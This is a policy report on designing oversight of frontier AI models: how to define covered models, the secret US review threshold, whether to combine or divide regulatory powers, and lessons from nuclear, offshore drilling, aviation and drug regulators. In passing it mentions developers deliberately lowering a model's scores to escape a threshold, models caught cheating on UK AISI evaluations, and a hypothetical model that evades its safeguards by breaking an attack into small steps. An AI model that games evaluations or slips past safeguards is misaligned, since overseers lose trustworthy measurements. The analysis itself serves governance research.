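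Suppose Birch's developer wants the body to cover Elm but not its own Cedar. It could argue for a 60% weight on biology and a threshold of 68, which would have that effect. The argument might even be correct, since biological weapons are a grave danger and Elm is better at biology than Cedar. Someone who saw only the final rule could not tell whether the company had argued for it out of concern about biological weapons or out of self-interest.

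Small measurement errors and small manipulations can also change which models need permission. Elm exceeds that threshold by one point, so if repeated runs of the test vary by two points, Elm could need permission after one run and not after another. Under the hacking-heavy formula, which has a threshold of 70, Dogwood's developer could avoid needing permission by making the model worse at office work. Reducing its office-work score from 40 to 34 would lower the combined score to 69.8 without reducing its hacking ability.

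A separate threshold for each danger would prevent that trick. If a score of 90 on hacking or 80 on biology were enough for designation, Alder, Birch and Dogwood would all need permission, however badly they did at anything else. Hassabis writes of "certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks", which allows either this method or a combined score. Separate thresholds are better, but somebody still has to set them.

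### Computing power and company size

A legislature can remove most of this discretion by defining frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). New York, Illinois and a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, use the same figure, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

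A testing body can do little to manipulate a line like this, because the legislature sets the number and the rest comes from the developer's records. Developers can do more to manipulate it. They can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to give the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

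The 10²⁶ threshold also goes out of date quickly. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, of roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach the same ability, and Tech Trenches cites another Epoch estimate that training efficiency roughly triples annually. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the European line. A fixed compute threshold could therefore cover hundreds of ordinary models while missing a few dangerous ones.

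The same trend has the opposite effect on a fixed benchmark score. As the cost of reaching the score falls, rules meant for large developers start to cover small teams unless someone keeps raising the score. Hassabis intends the body to do that, but whoever raises the score has discretion over which developers the rules cover, which a compute threshold is meant to remove.

Company size changes more slowly than either. SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which protects start-ups and is fairly easy to check. A company might stay under the limit by putting its model in a separate firm, though a law can count related firms together. The larger problem is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. Dogwood's developer has an excellent hacking model but few customers, so it would escape the strictest rules. Thomas wants the power to designate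 companies case by case when they have clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules, but that brings back some of the discretion.

Thomas would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and replace it with a test of capability as the science improves. He wants the government supervisor, not the industry body, to decide when to make the change and where to set the new threshold, because membership determines who votes on the rules and who bears their cost. Maldonado would have CAISI write a definition based on capability, in consultation with the private sector. Like Hassabis, both would let the definition change with the technology, but they would not let an organisation funded by the companies set it.

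### The secret American threshold

The executive order of June 2026 already uses a benchmark threshold that outsiders can't see. Section 3(a) clearly classifies the benchmarking process but leaves slight doubt about whether the threshold is classified too. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is, and that officials will share the threshold only "as appropriate".

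The framework that tells developers how to take part is a separate document. It isn't classified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Companies helped to write the framework. The order tells agencies to design it "with AI developers", and Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. It is much less clear that they helped to set the secret threshold. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* repeats a TechTimes claim that five companies were co-designing it. But the same article wrongly describes the review as mandatory, and the order gives the job of setting the threshold to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian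 cybersecurity agency.

That still gave them a chance to influence who is covered, because the framework excludes open-weight models and the order does not. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework also rules out restricting open models after release. Three companies, all of which sell closed models, had helped revise the framework, but nobody has shown that they asked for the exclusion. It is also unclear whether they benefit from it, since their open-weight competitors escape the review. But Nolan found that some people think the exclusion could hurt open-weight developers, because customers may prefer models that appear to have government approval.

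Even the companies at the August meeting had to work from memory, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text (Axios, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Smaller and open-source developers were generally not invited. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the document. Firms that missed the briefing may stay out of the voluntary review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

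Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, gives a good reason for some of the secrecy, which is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that small companies and independent researchers can't find out what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress. Her reason justifies hiding the test tasks much better than hiding the threshold. The secrecy also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no earlier decisions to go on. A developer that submits several models learns something from each decision, and if officials designate one model but not a slightly weaker one, it has a good idea of where the threshold is.

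The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Hassabis's Standards Body would have the same two powers. The companies might have less influence over an intelligence agency than over a body they paid for, but outsiders would be less likely to notice the agency's errors.

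### Whether the law can contain the power

Supporters of a single body can reply that every regulator has to define what it regulates, and that if public bodies fail to do so, others can do it instead. In the European Union, the bodies responsible for technical standards on high-risk AI systems missed their August 2025 deadline. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how companies have been working out their own definitions of compliance in the meantime, and warns that courts may judge companies by documents the companies wrote themselves. A Standards Body with an independent majority would be better than leaving the definitions to companies.

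The reply is right that somebody must have the power, but how well the law could limit it depends on the details. Congress could settle those in the statute that the last stage of Hassabis's plan needs. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system without a basis in legislation. A statute could name the dangers that count, set the first threshold, specify who may change it and require published reasons for each change.

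A bill that left the body to define "Frontier-class" would probably meet the objection that helped to sink Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Introduced in 2022, the act regulated "high-impact" systems but left the details to later regulations. Critics said they could not judge rules that did not yet exist, and the bill died in 2025. But too much detail causes trouble later. American employers who use AI to screen job applicants still work under federal guidelines from 1978, written for paper-and-pencil tests.

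A testing body for frontier models could publish what its tests cover and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as a driving authority can with its theory test. This would do a lot of good with little risk to security. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests something similar, with classified tests for the review itself and a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that lets developers know whether they are covered. Developers could then plan for the review before they began training.

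Appeals protect developers less than they appear to. The order of June 2026 creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Thomas would let a developer appeal from the industry body to its government supervisor and then to a federal court, which is much better. But if a model earns most of its money in a few months and the body revises its tests every quarter, the disputed test may no longer be in use when a judge rules on it. An appeal is therefore more useful against a pattern of unfair decisions than against a single one. Europe's rebuttal procedure at least lets a developer make its case when its model is being designated.

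An appeal also corrects only the mistake of covering a company that should be exempt, because a company that the body wrongly leaves out won't complain. FINRA offers a small example of wrongly leaving companies out. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it applied the label to none of them, Kahn reports, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigators, counted at least 13 that deserved it. Thomas thinks rivalry among AI developers would help, because each wants the others to face scrutiny. That might work when one large company's model escapes review, but not when all the large companies benefit from the same gap, such as a threshold just above their cheaper models. In that case, the government supervisor would need the power to designate a model that the industry body had left out.

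## Arguments for and against putting all the powers in one body

If a government supervisor could overrule an industry body on designation, two organisations would already share one of the five powers. The best-known plans mostly concentrate the powers in one body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the proposals that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had published by July 2026 and found that all three would create a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to dangerous models. Altman's version is a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Amodei's plan is less concentrated than it sounds because it would let authorised private firms do the testing.

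### What one body would do better

One argument for putting all the powers in one body is that it would make better use of scarce testers. Nguyen and colleagues think that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way will be the scarcest resource, and more and more of them work in the private sector. Suppose a government can hire 60. A single body could assign 20 each to hacking, biology and loss of control. Five bodies with 12 testers each would have four per subject, and might repeat one another's experiments without knowing it. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise their regulators, lists less duplication and fewer "turf wars" among the benefits of combining missions.

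The shortage of testers is a good reason to have one large testing laboratory, but a weak reason to give that laboratory the other powers, which require different skills. An office that applies a computing threshold needs people who can read a developer's records, and an appeals panel needs people who can weigh evidence.

A single body could also act on its findings faster, because the tester who discovers a problem and the official who can restrict the model would work for the same organisation and need no new security clearances or information-sharing agreement. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009), a study of agencies with several goals, illustrates the difficulty of dividing the work. If separate agencies ran logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same public land, they would have to negotiate over each part of it. The government might then create another agency to coordinate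 them, which would inherit all the conflicts it was meant to remove. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) similarly concludes from a formal model that competing missions harm an agency's work, but that one agency can still do better than several when the tasks need coordination.

Tests also improve when the people who write them have to run them. When UK AISI ran its own evaluations, it caught models cheating. A standards committee that read only the scores might have mistaken them for progress. This is probably the strongest argument for combining the powers, but it supports combining only standard-setting and verification.

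The last argument for a single body is that the public can hold it responsible. In a case about the president's control of officials, the Supreme Court warned that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability" (quoted in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*). The Court was worried about officials whom the president could not easily remove, not about the number of agencies, but its warning also applies to dividing power among agencies. If five bodies share the decision to release a model that later does serious harm, each can truthfully say that it did its own part. However, outsiders can blame a single body only if they find out that it failed, and a body that writes the tests, runs them and decides what to publish also controls most of the evidence.

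### What division would prevent

An official who recalls a model they approved has to admit a mistake. Barkow (2013), in *Prosecutorial Administration*, describes a similar problem in the US Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes and is also involved in clemency and forensic science. Clemency often means reconsidering a sentence that the department's own prosecutors won. Barkow argues that agencies with competing mandates follow the dominant one, which in this department is obtaining convictions. The prosecutors are under pressure from current cases and may develop habits of mind that make a broader view difficult, but she doesn't think they are dishonest.

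Biber argues that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it interferes with one that is easy to measure, even when nobody has captured the agency and its staff want what Congress wants. Reviews that a testing body finishes on time are easy to count, but the dangerous abilities it misses can't be counted until somebody finds them. On this theory, the body would hurry its reviews and spend too little time looking for its own mistakes. A catastrophe would be easy to see, though, so some officials might instead hold back safe models to protect themselves.

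The evidence for these effects is weaker than the theory. Carrigan and Poole report that agencies perform worse when their priorities are unclear, but most of the studies they review concern agencies that regulate an industry and also do something else, such as promote it or collect revenue from it. All five powers over frontier models are regulatory. They cite less evidence that different kinds of regulation also compete within one agency. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) disputes the common view that conflicting missions explain the regulatory failures behind the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima disaster.

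Another danger is that a licensor can demand things that no rule requires. Barkow's earlier article, *Institutional Design and the Policing of Prosecutors* (2009), explains how prosecutors get a similar power. She writes that about 95% of federal criminal cases end without a trial. If going to trial put the defendant at no disadvantage, a prosecutor could not demand more in a plea bargain than the defendant expected to get from a court. Because a trial can bring a much longer sentence, the prosecutor can demand more, and in practice often decides the outcome.

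A developer can be in much the same position. Suppose a model earns most of its money in six months and an appeal takes four. The licensor offers to approve it tomorrow if the company agrees to drop customers in a particular country, which the law does not require. The company will rationally accept any condition that costs it less than four months of sales, even if it is sure to win the appeal. Some of these concessions might make the model safer, but the public couldn't tell them from the political ones, and a rival that negotiated badly would operate under different rules. A licensor that had to approve any model with a passing report from a separate tester would have much less to bargain with.

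### Capture and political pressure

If one body holds all the powers, a company has only one organisation to influence and a president has only one to control. According to Carrigan and Poole, lawsuits by the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law fell almost immediately after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981, and rose just as abruptly when he left. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Barkow lists shared or divided authority among the defences against capture in *Insulating Agencies*. She notes that more familiar protections, such as multi-member commissions whose members the president can't freely dismiss, have often failed.

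Whether dividing the powers protects against industry capture depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an industry has a 20% chance of capturing any one body, and that capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. With a single body, the industry has a 20% chance of blocking a restriction on a dangerous model. If three bodies must all agree to the restriction, the industry needs to capture only one, and its chance of blocking rises to 49%. If any of the three can impose the restriction alone, the industry must capture all of them, and its chance falls to 0.8%.

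By the same arithmetic, adding bodies can make it easier for a president to punish a company. If any one of three bodies can restrict a model, the president needs to control only one. A government therefore can't fully protect against both lax and vindictive regulators just by adding bodies. For each decision, it has to choose which mistake it fears more, and it could reasonably let one body impose a short suspension but require two to agree to a permanent ban. The arithmetic also holds only if the bodies are independent of each other. Three agencies whose heads the president can fire at will offer little more protection against the president than one does.

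Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that industry fees cause capture, though this is a common worry. Timing may matter more than funding. *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply to Barkow, points out that advice on designing agencies doesn't explain how to repair one that an industry has already captured, and that Congress might take a very long time to restructure it. This supports dividing the powers at the start, before any agency has a jurisdiction to defend.

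The remaining objection to a single body is that nobody independent would check its tests. Nguyen and colleagues want to separate the safety specifications, the shared testing equipment and the evaluations, structurally and financially. Industry money could pay for the equipment but not for the specifications. Biber describes weaker and stronger outside checks. One agency can comment on another's decisions, which takes few resources but is easy to ignore, or it can have the power to block them, which is more effective but causes delay and litigation. A published comment might be enough for a test of hacking ability, because other experts could see whether the criticism was right. If the test is secret, they can't, so the critic needs more formal power.

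### Which powers conflict

Drawing on economic theory, Biber calls two tasks complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. An agency tends to do complements well and to neglect one of a pair of substitutes. This distinction is useful for sorting the five powers.

The same body can usefully write tests and run them, because each run shows the writers what is wrong with the test. A second laboratory should be able to repeat the work, but there is little reason to keep the results from the writers. Testing also goes well with investigating incidents, which shows testers what they failed to look for. A tester could reasonably also have the power to order a brief hold on a model, since it has no approval of its own to defend.

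There is more conflict between writing the tests and designating which models need review. A body that does both has opportunities for favouritism, and it also affects its own workload when it sets the threshold for review. If a better test shows that 20 more models belong under the rules, the body has 20 more reviews to do. An understaffed body would be tempted to keep the old test, while one that wanted a bigger budget might lower the threshold. This conflict mostly disappears if a legislature or another agency sets the threshold.

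A body that both licenses and recalls models has a conflict of interest, because a thorough search for reasons to recall a model is also a search for its own mistakes in approving it. The licensor knows the licensing file best, so it should supply the evidence for a recall, but it shouldn't be the only body that can order one. The conflict is smaller when the developer has broken a condition of its licence, since the licensor can then act without admitting that the approval was wrong.

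Testing models and judging appeals against the results may be the worst two powers to combine in one body. A developer whose model fails will usually claim that the test was unsound or badly run. The testers have already considered both possibilities, at least informally, and rejected them. If they also judge the appeal, they have a reason to defend their first answer.

### Separate staff in one agency

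American law often deals with these conflicts by separating people inside an agency instead of creating another agency. The Supreme Court explained in a 1950 deportation case that Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946 partly to reduce the harm from having one person act as both prosecutor and judge. Under the relevant rule, now section 554(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it, or a factually related case, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators or privately consult anyone about a disputed fact.

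Under the Energy Department's nuclear safety rules, for example, the enforcement director investigates and prosecutes violations. Once a case goes to a formal hearing, the director may not privately discuss its merits with the official who will decide it (eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations).

This protection would cover much less of a frontier-model regulator's work than its supporters might expect. Section 554 applies only where another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. It does not apply to decisions that rest solely on tests, which could include a refusal because a model scored above a fixed limit. Its separation rule also exempts applications for initial licences, and a developer's request to release a new model would probably count as one. The rule exempts the heads of the agency too, so the people who approved a model could vote on whether to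 recall it. The rule could apply to a recall, which is not an initial licence, but only if Congress required a formal hearing and the decision rested on more than test results. A statute on frontier models would therefore need its own separation rules.

The Constitution requires even less. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, for practising under another name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. The board then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower federal court stopped the hearing, reasoning that the board could not fairly judge charges from its own investigation.

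The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that combining investigation and judgement does not by itself violate due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. A challenger has to overcome a presumption that officials are honest and show an intolerable risk of actual bias or prejudgement, for instance because the decision-maker stands to gain money. The Court noted that an appeals court had earlier allowed an aviation board to publicly blame a crash on pilot error and then hear the pilot's appeal against his suspension.

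*Withrow* is still the accepted view, although *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) raises a substantial question about it. *Williams* did not concern agencies. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not sit in a death penalty case in which he had, as district attorney, approved seeking the death penalty.

In *Withrow*, the Court called the objection to combining the powers "substantial" and left the choice to legislatures, so the case should not be read as advice to combine them. The Court was also concerned with bias against the person under investigation, whereas a regulator that defends a mistaken approval is biased in the developer's favour. The developer then has no reason to sue, and the people at risk might not know there was anything to sue about.

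Separating staff also has a drawback. Carrigan and Poole warn that an agency can lose the benefits of combining missions if it puts even informal barriers between its staff. A strict rule might stop the tester who best understands a flaw from explaining it privately to the official who has to act. This matters less if the tester can give the same explanation as a witness at a hearing, but hearings take time to arrange.

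### When the test was wrong

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model introduced at the start of this report, goes on sale in June and nobody breaks its safeguards. This time a single authority holds all five powers. The authority tested Heron's hacking ability on ten simulated intrusions, with safeguards on and one hour for each, and Heron completed none. In September a tester allows a full day for each intrusion, and Heron completes eight because it breaks the work into small steps that its safeguards don't detect as an attack. Four other models on sale passed the same one-hour test.

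When the authority works well, the tester tells the director, who restricts Heron that afternoon. The people who wrote the test understand the flaw at once and retest the other four models within a week.

But the director signed Heron's approval and has told the legislature that the review was rigorous. She could ask for more runs, question whether a real attacker would wait a day, or let the company fix the safeguards quietly while Heron stays on sale. She could defend any of these choices, so she might delay without deciding to conceal anything. The company would be happy to keep quiet, and the tester works for her.

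If the powers are divided, the laboratory sends its finding to the standards institute and the licensing authority. The laboratory blames the institute's one-hour limit, the institute replies that the laboratory should have noticed the limit was too short, and nobody at the licensing authority can settle the argument. Heron stays on sale during the dispute. However, because three organisations have the finding, none of them can suppress it alone.

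The choice depends on how likely the director is to act promptly and how long the separate bodies would take. Suppose the single authority restricts Heron in two days if the director acts promptly, but otherwise only when an outsider finds the same flaw after 60 days, while the separate bodies take 15 days. If *p* is the probability that the director acts promptly, the single authority takes 2*p* + 60(1 − *p*) days on average, which is less than 15 only if *p* is above about 78%. If the licensing authority could restrict Heron on the laboratory's preliminary report and settle the blame later, the separate bodies might take five days, and the single authority would be faster only if *p* were above about 95%.

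These figures assume that both systems discover the flaw on the same day, but one might find it sooner. One large authority sees every model and could notice a pattern that a smaller laboratory would miss. But a second laboratory might never have adopted the one-hour limit, and could have caught the problem before June.

A single authority could make a timely recall more likely by giving the decision to an official who had no part in the approval and requiring testers to send that official their findings directly. If the decision took three days instead of two, the extra day would do far less harm than a two-month delay by a director. The arrangement would be much weaker if the director could dismiss that official or decide which findings to send.

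## What other industries show

Several American regulators have held most of these powers at once, so there is some record of how officials respond when their own approvals go wrong. That record is hard to interpret because each disaster had several causes, and Congress often changed an agency's rules and budget along with its structure. Carrigan warned against reducing conflict between a regulator's goals at the expense of coordination, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

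| Regulator | Powers it held together | What other bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), until 1975 | Standards, verification, licensing and emergency power, plus promotion of the industry | Outside experts advised on reactor safety |
| Minerals Management Service (MMS), until 2010 | Standards, verification, permits and power to halt drilling, plus revenue collection | Nothing comparable |
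| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Standards, verification, licensing and emergency power | A separate board investigates accidents |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Standards, verification and licensing | Companies run the trials; only the health secretary can suspend an approval at once |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Standards and verification | One body does research, another hears appeals, and courts order emergency closures |

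Designation is missing from the table because Congress mostly settled it in the statutes. Nobody needs a secret benchmark to recognise a nuclear reactor.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

Congress expected the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to make nuclear power succeed and to keep it safe. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in a history of the period that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial reactors.

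The conflict was clearest over emergency cooling. A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. By the late 1960s new reactors were so large that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency systems that engineers had hardly tested. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho. According to a second NRC history, however, the agency diverted money from the project to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal".

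In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core 9 inches long. A power reactor's core was 144 inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive, but it cast doubt on the calculations behind the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) approvals. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities wanted faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the agency issued interim cooling standards before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

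Public hearings on those standards took 135 days and led to revisions that the NRC's history calls small but important. So the AEC's engineers may not have been far wrong, and the same history credits them with imposing requirements over the industry's protests. The AEC's worst failure was concealment, and its main motive was to promote nuclear power. A regulator with no reactor programme to protect would still have had its earlier licences to defend, but less reason to underfund safety research.

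The AEC had already tried separating its regulators from its other staff, giving them their own director in 1961 and moving them to a different site in 1963. But the same commissioners remained in charge of both groups, and funding still went to the breeder reactor.

The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act* of October 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave development and weapons work to a new energy research agency and all licensing and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The split took promotion away from the regulator but left the regulatory powers in one body. Critics of nuclear power had wanted this because they didn't trust the AEC to regulate an industry it also promoted. Nixon wanted it after the oil embargo because he thought a specialised agency would license plants faster.

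The act gave most of the laboratories to the other agency, so Section 205 requires every federal agency to supply research that the NRC requests, at the NRC's expense, and to give it information and access to facilities. A civilian regulator of frontier models would need a similar right if the best hacking tests belonged to the NSA.

Four years after the NRC opened, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of a reactor core melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Congress had changed the agency's legal purpose, but the staff had come from the AEC and kept their habits.

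The inquiry also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. When a problem affected many plants, staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. During the review of the Three Mile Island reactor, advisers raised a question about unlikely accidents. Staff labelled it generic, and the reactor got its licence two years later with the question still open. Because the NRC, unlike the AEC, had no duty to promote nuclear power, its record is better evidence of a conflict between the regulatory powers themselves.

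The NRC also had a small problem with how equipment was classified. Its reviewers concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related", and the utility initially decided which equipment got that label. The relief valve that stuck open didn't have it because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve didn't have it because the relief valve was in front. Each exemption made some sense separately, but together they left both valves outside the main review.

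Too much separation caused some of the trouble. To stay impartial as judges, the commissioners had adopted rules against private contact with staff, and they had become isolated from licensing and management. The inquiry considered the rules unnecessarily strict. In 1978 an inspector tried for about five months to get his office to take seriously an incident in which operators at another plant had shut off emergency cooling. He finally met two commissioners a week before operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. Poor operator training and a confusing control room also contributed to the accident, and neither had much to do with how the government divided its powers.

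The arrangement has nevertheless lasted. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. Reformers are now trying to speed it up again. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) finds that the current reforms improve efficiency but warns against undermining the agency's independence.

### The Minerals Management Service

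The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, wrote the drilling rules, inspected the rigs and collected the government's revenue from the leases. In April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency's break-up because of its "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to The Regulatory Review.

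According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the national commission that investigated the spill also saw a conflict, concluding that the MMS had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". An agency that collects royalties can calculate how much money it loses by stopping a well, but not how many spills it prevents.

However, much of what the commission found had little to do with revenue. The MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is holding back oil and gas. The crew ran one but misread it, which was a major contributor to the blowout. The agency also had no detailed rules for testing the cement that stabilises a well. The commission wrote that responsibility for such gaps was "best not assigned to MMS alone" (reproduced on a landowners' blog in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011).

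Money and expertise were part of the problem. The agency's funding stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the in-house expertise to enforce the rules (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011). Political preferences had also shifted towards production in the years before the spill, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*. A separate safety agency with the same budget, engineers and political climate could easily have missed the same dangers.

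Salazar's reorganisation eventually produced three bodies, one for revenue, one for leasing and environmental review, and one for safety. In July 2026 a later Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bodies back together. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says that the two had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and that separating them made coordination harder and limited where the department could send its people. These problems are plausible, especially as the two bodies already shared office locations, but the order doesn't quantify them.

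The order also claims that the root causes of the disaster were mainly failures by companies, not defects in how the MMS was organised. Companies did cause the blowout, but that does not clear the agency whose job was to supervise them. The department also says the merger will help it pursue the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so it has its own reasons to prefer this account. Former investigators have warned that recombining the bodies could harm safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration has also proposed cutting their combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. If safety gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the cuts were responsible.

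Even this administration left revenue collection separate to avoid a conflict of interest. The dispute is now about whether the people who lease the seabed should work alongside the people who inspect operations there. Experience since 2010 can't settle it, because Interior also tightened its rules on controlling wells, required companies to manage safety systematically and expanded inspections. Any improvement could have come from those changes.

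### The FAA, Boeing and the accident investigator

The FAA writes safety standards for aircraft, certifies each design and can ground a model. It does not do all the checking itself. The law allows it to delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA but remain on the company's payroll. They have a conflict of interest similar to that of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they grade.

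Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate more in order to speed up certification. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

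Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the aircraft's development. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. That weakens one argument for a single body, since colleagues in the same agency can also fail to share what they know.

The FAA's conduct between the crashes is the best evidence in these cases of how a licensor judges its own approval. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the design. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA followed on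 13 March, saying that new satellite data had linked the two accidents.

The delay fits the theory that officials defend their own decisions, but it also fits an honest, mistaken belief that the instructions to pilots had made the aircraft safe enough. A statutory duty to promote the industry is a poor explanation, because Congress had removed promotion from the FAA's mission in 1996, after an earlier crash. Whatever the reason for the delay, passengers benefited because foreign authorities could act without the FAA's agreement.

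The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't write rules, certify aircraft or ground them. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 because it reasoned that an investigator must be free to criticise the regulator. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the inquiries into the two 737 MAX crashes, and the NTSB took part because an American company had designed the aircraft. In September 2019 it concluded that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure without all the alarms that would accompany a real one. It recommended that the FAA review how manufacturers make such assumptions. Because the board had played no part in approving the aircraft, it wasn't judging its own decision.

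The drawback of that independence is that the FAA can reject or delay the NTSB's recommendations. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the NTSB recommended changes to make fuel-tank vapour less flammable. The FAA must respond to a recommendation within 90 days, but it did not issue a final rule until 2008, partly because the early technical solutions were expensive. An investigator of frontier models with the same powers could explain a failure well and still wait several model generations for anyone to act.

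After the MAX crashes, Congress kept certification at the FAA rather than breaking up the agency. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. When a panel blew out of a different version of the MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day. It had the same combination of powers as in 2018, but the failure was much more visible, and FAA officials would have remembered the earlier delay.

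### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA decides what evidence a new medicine needs, judges whether the company has supplied it and approves the medicine for sale. It has done most of this since 1938, so combining these powers is at least workable. Companies design, run and pay for the trials, but the FDA can block a trial before it starts, inspect the clinics and analyse the patients' data itself. A frontier-model regulator could work similarly, with developers running most of the tests and officials checking the raw results.

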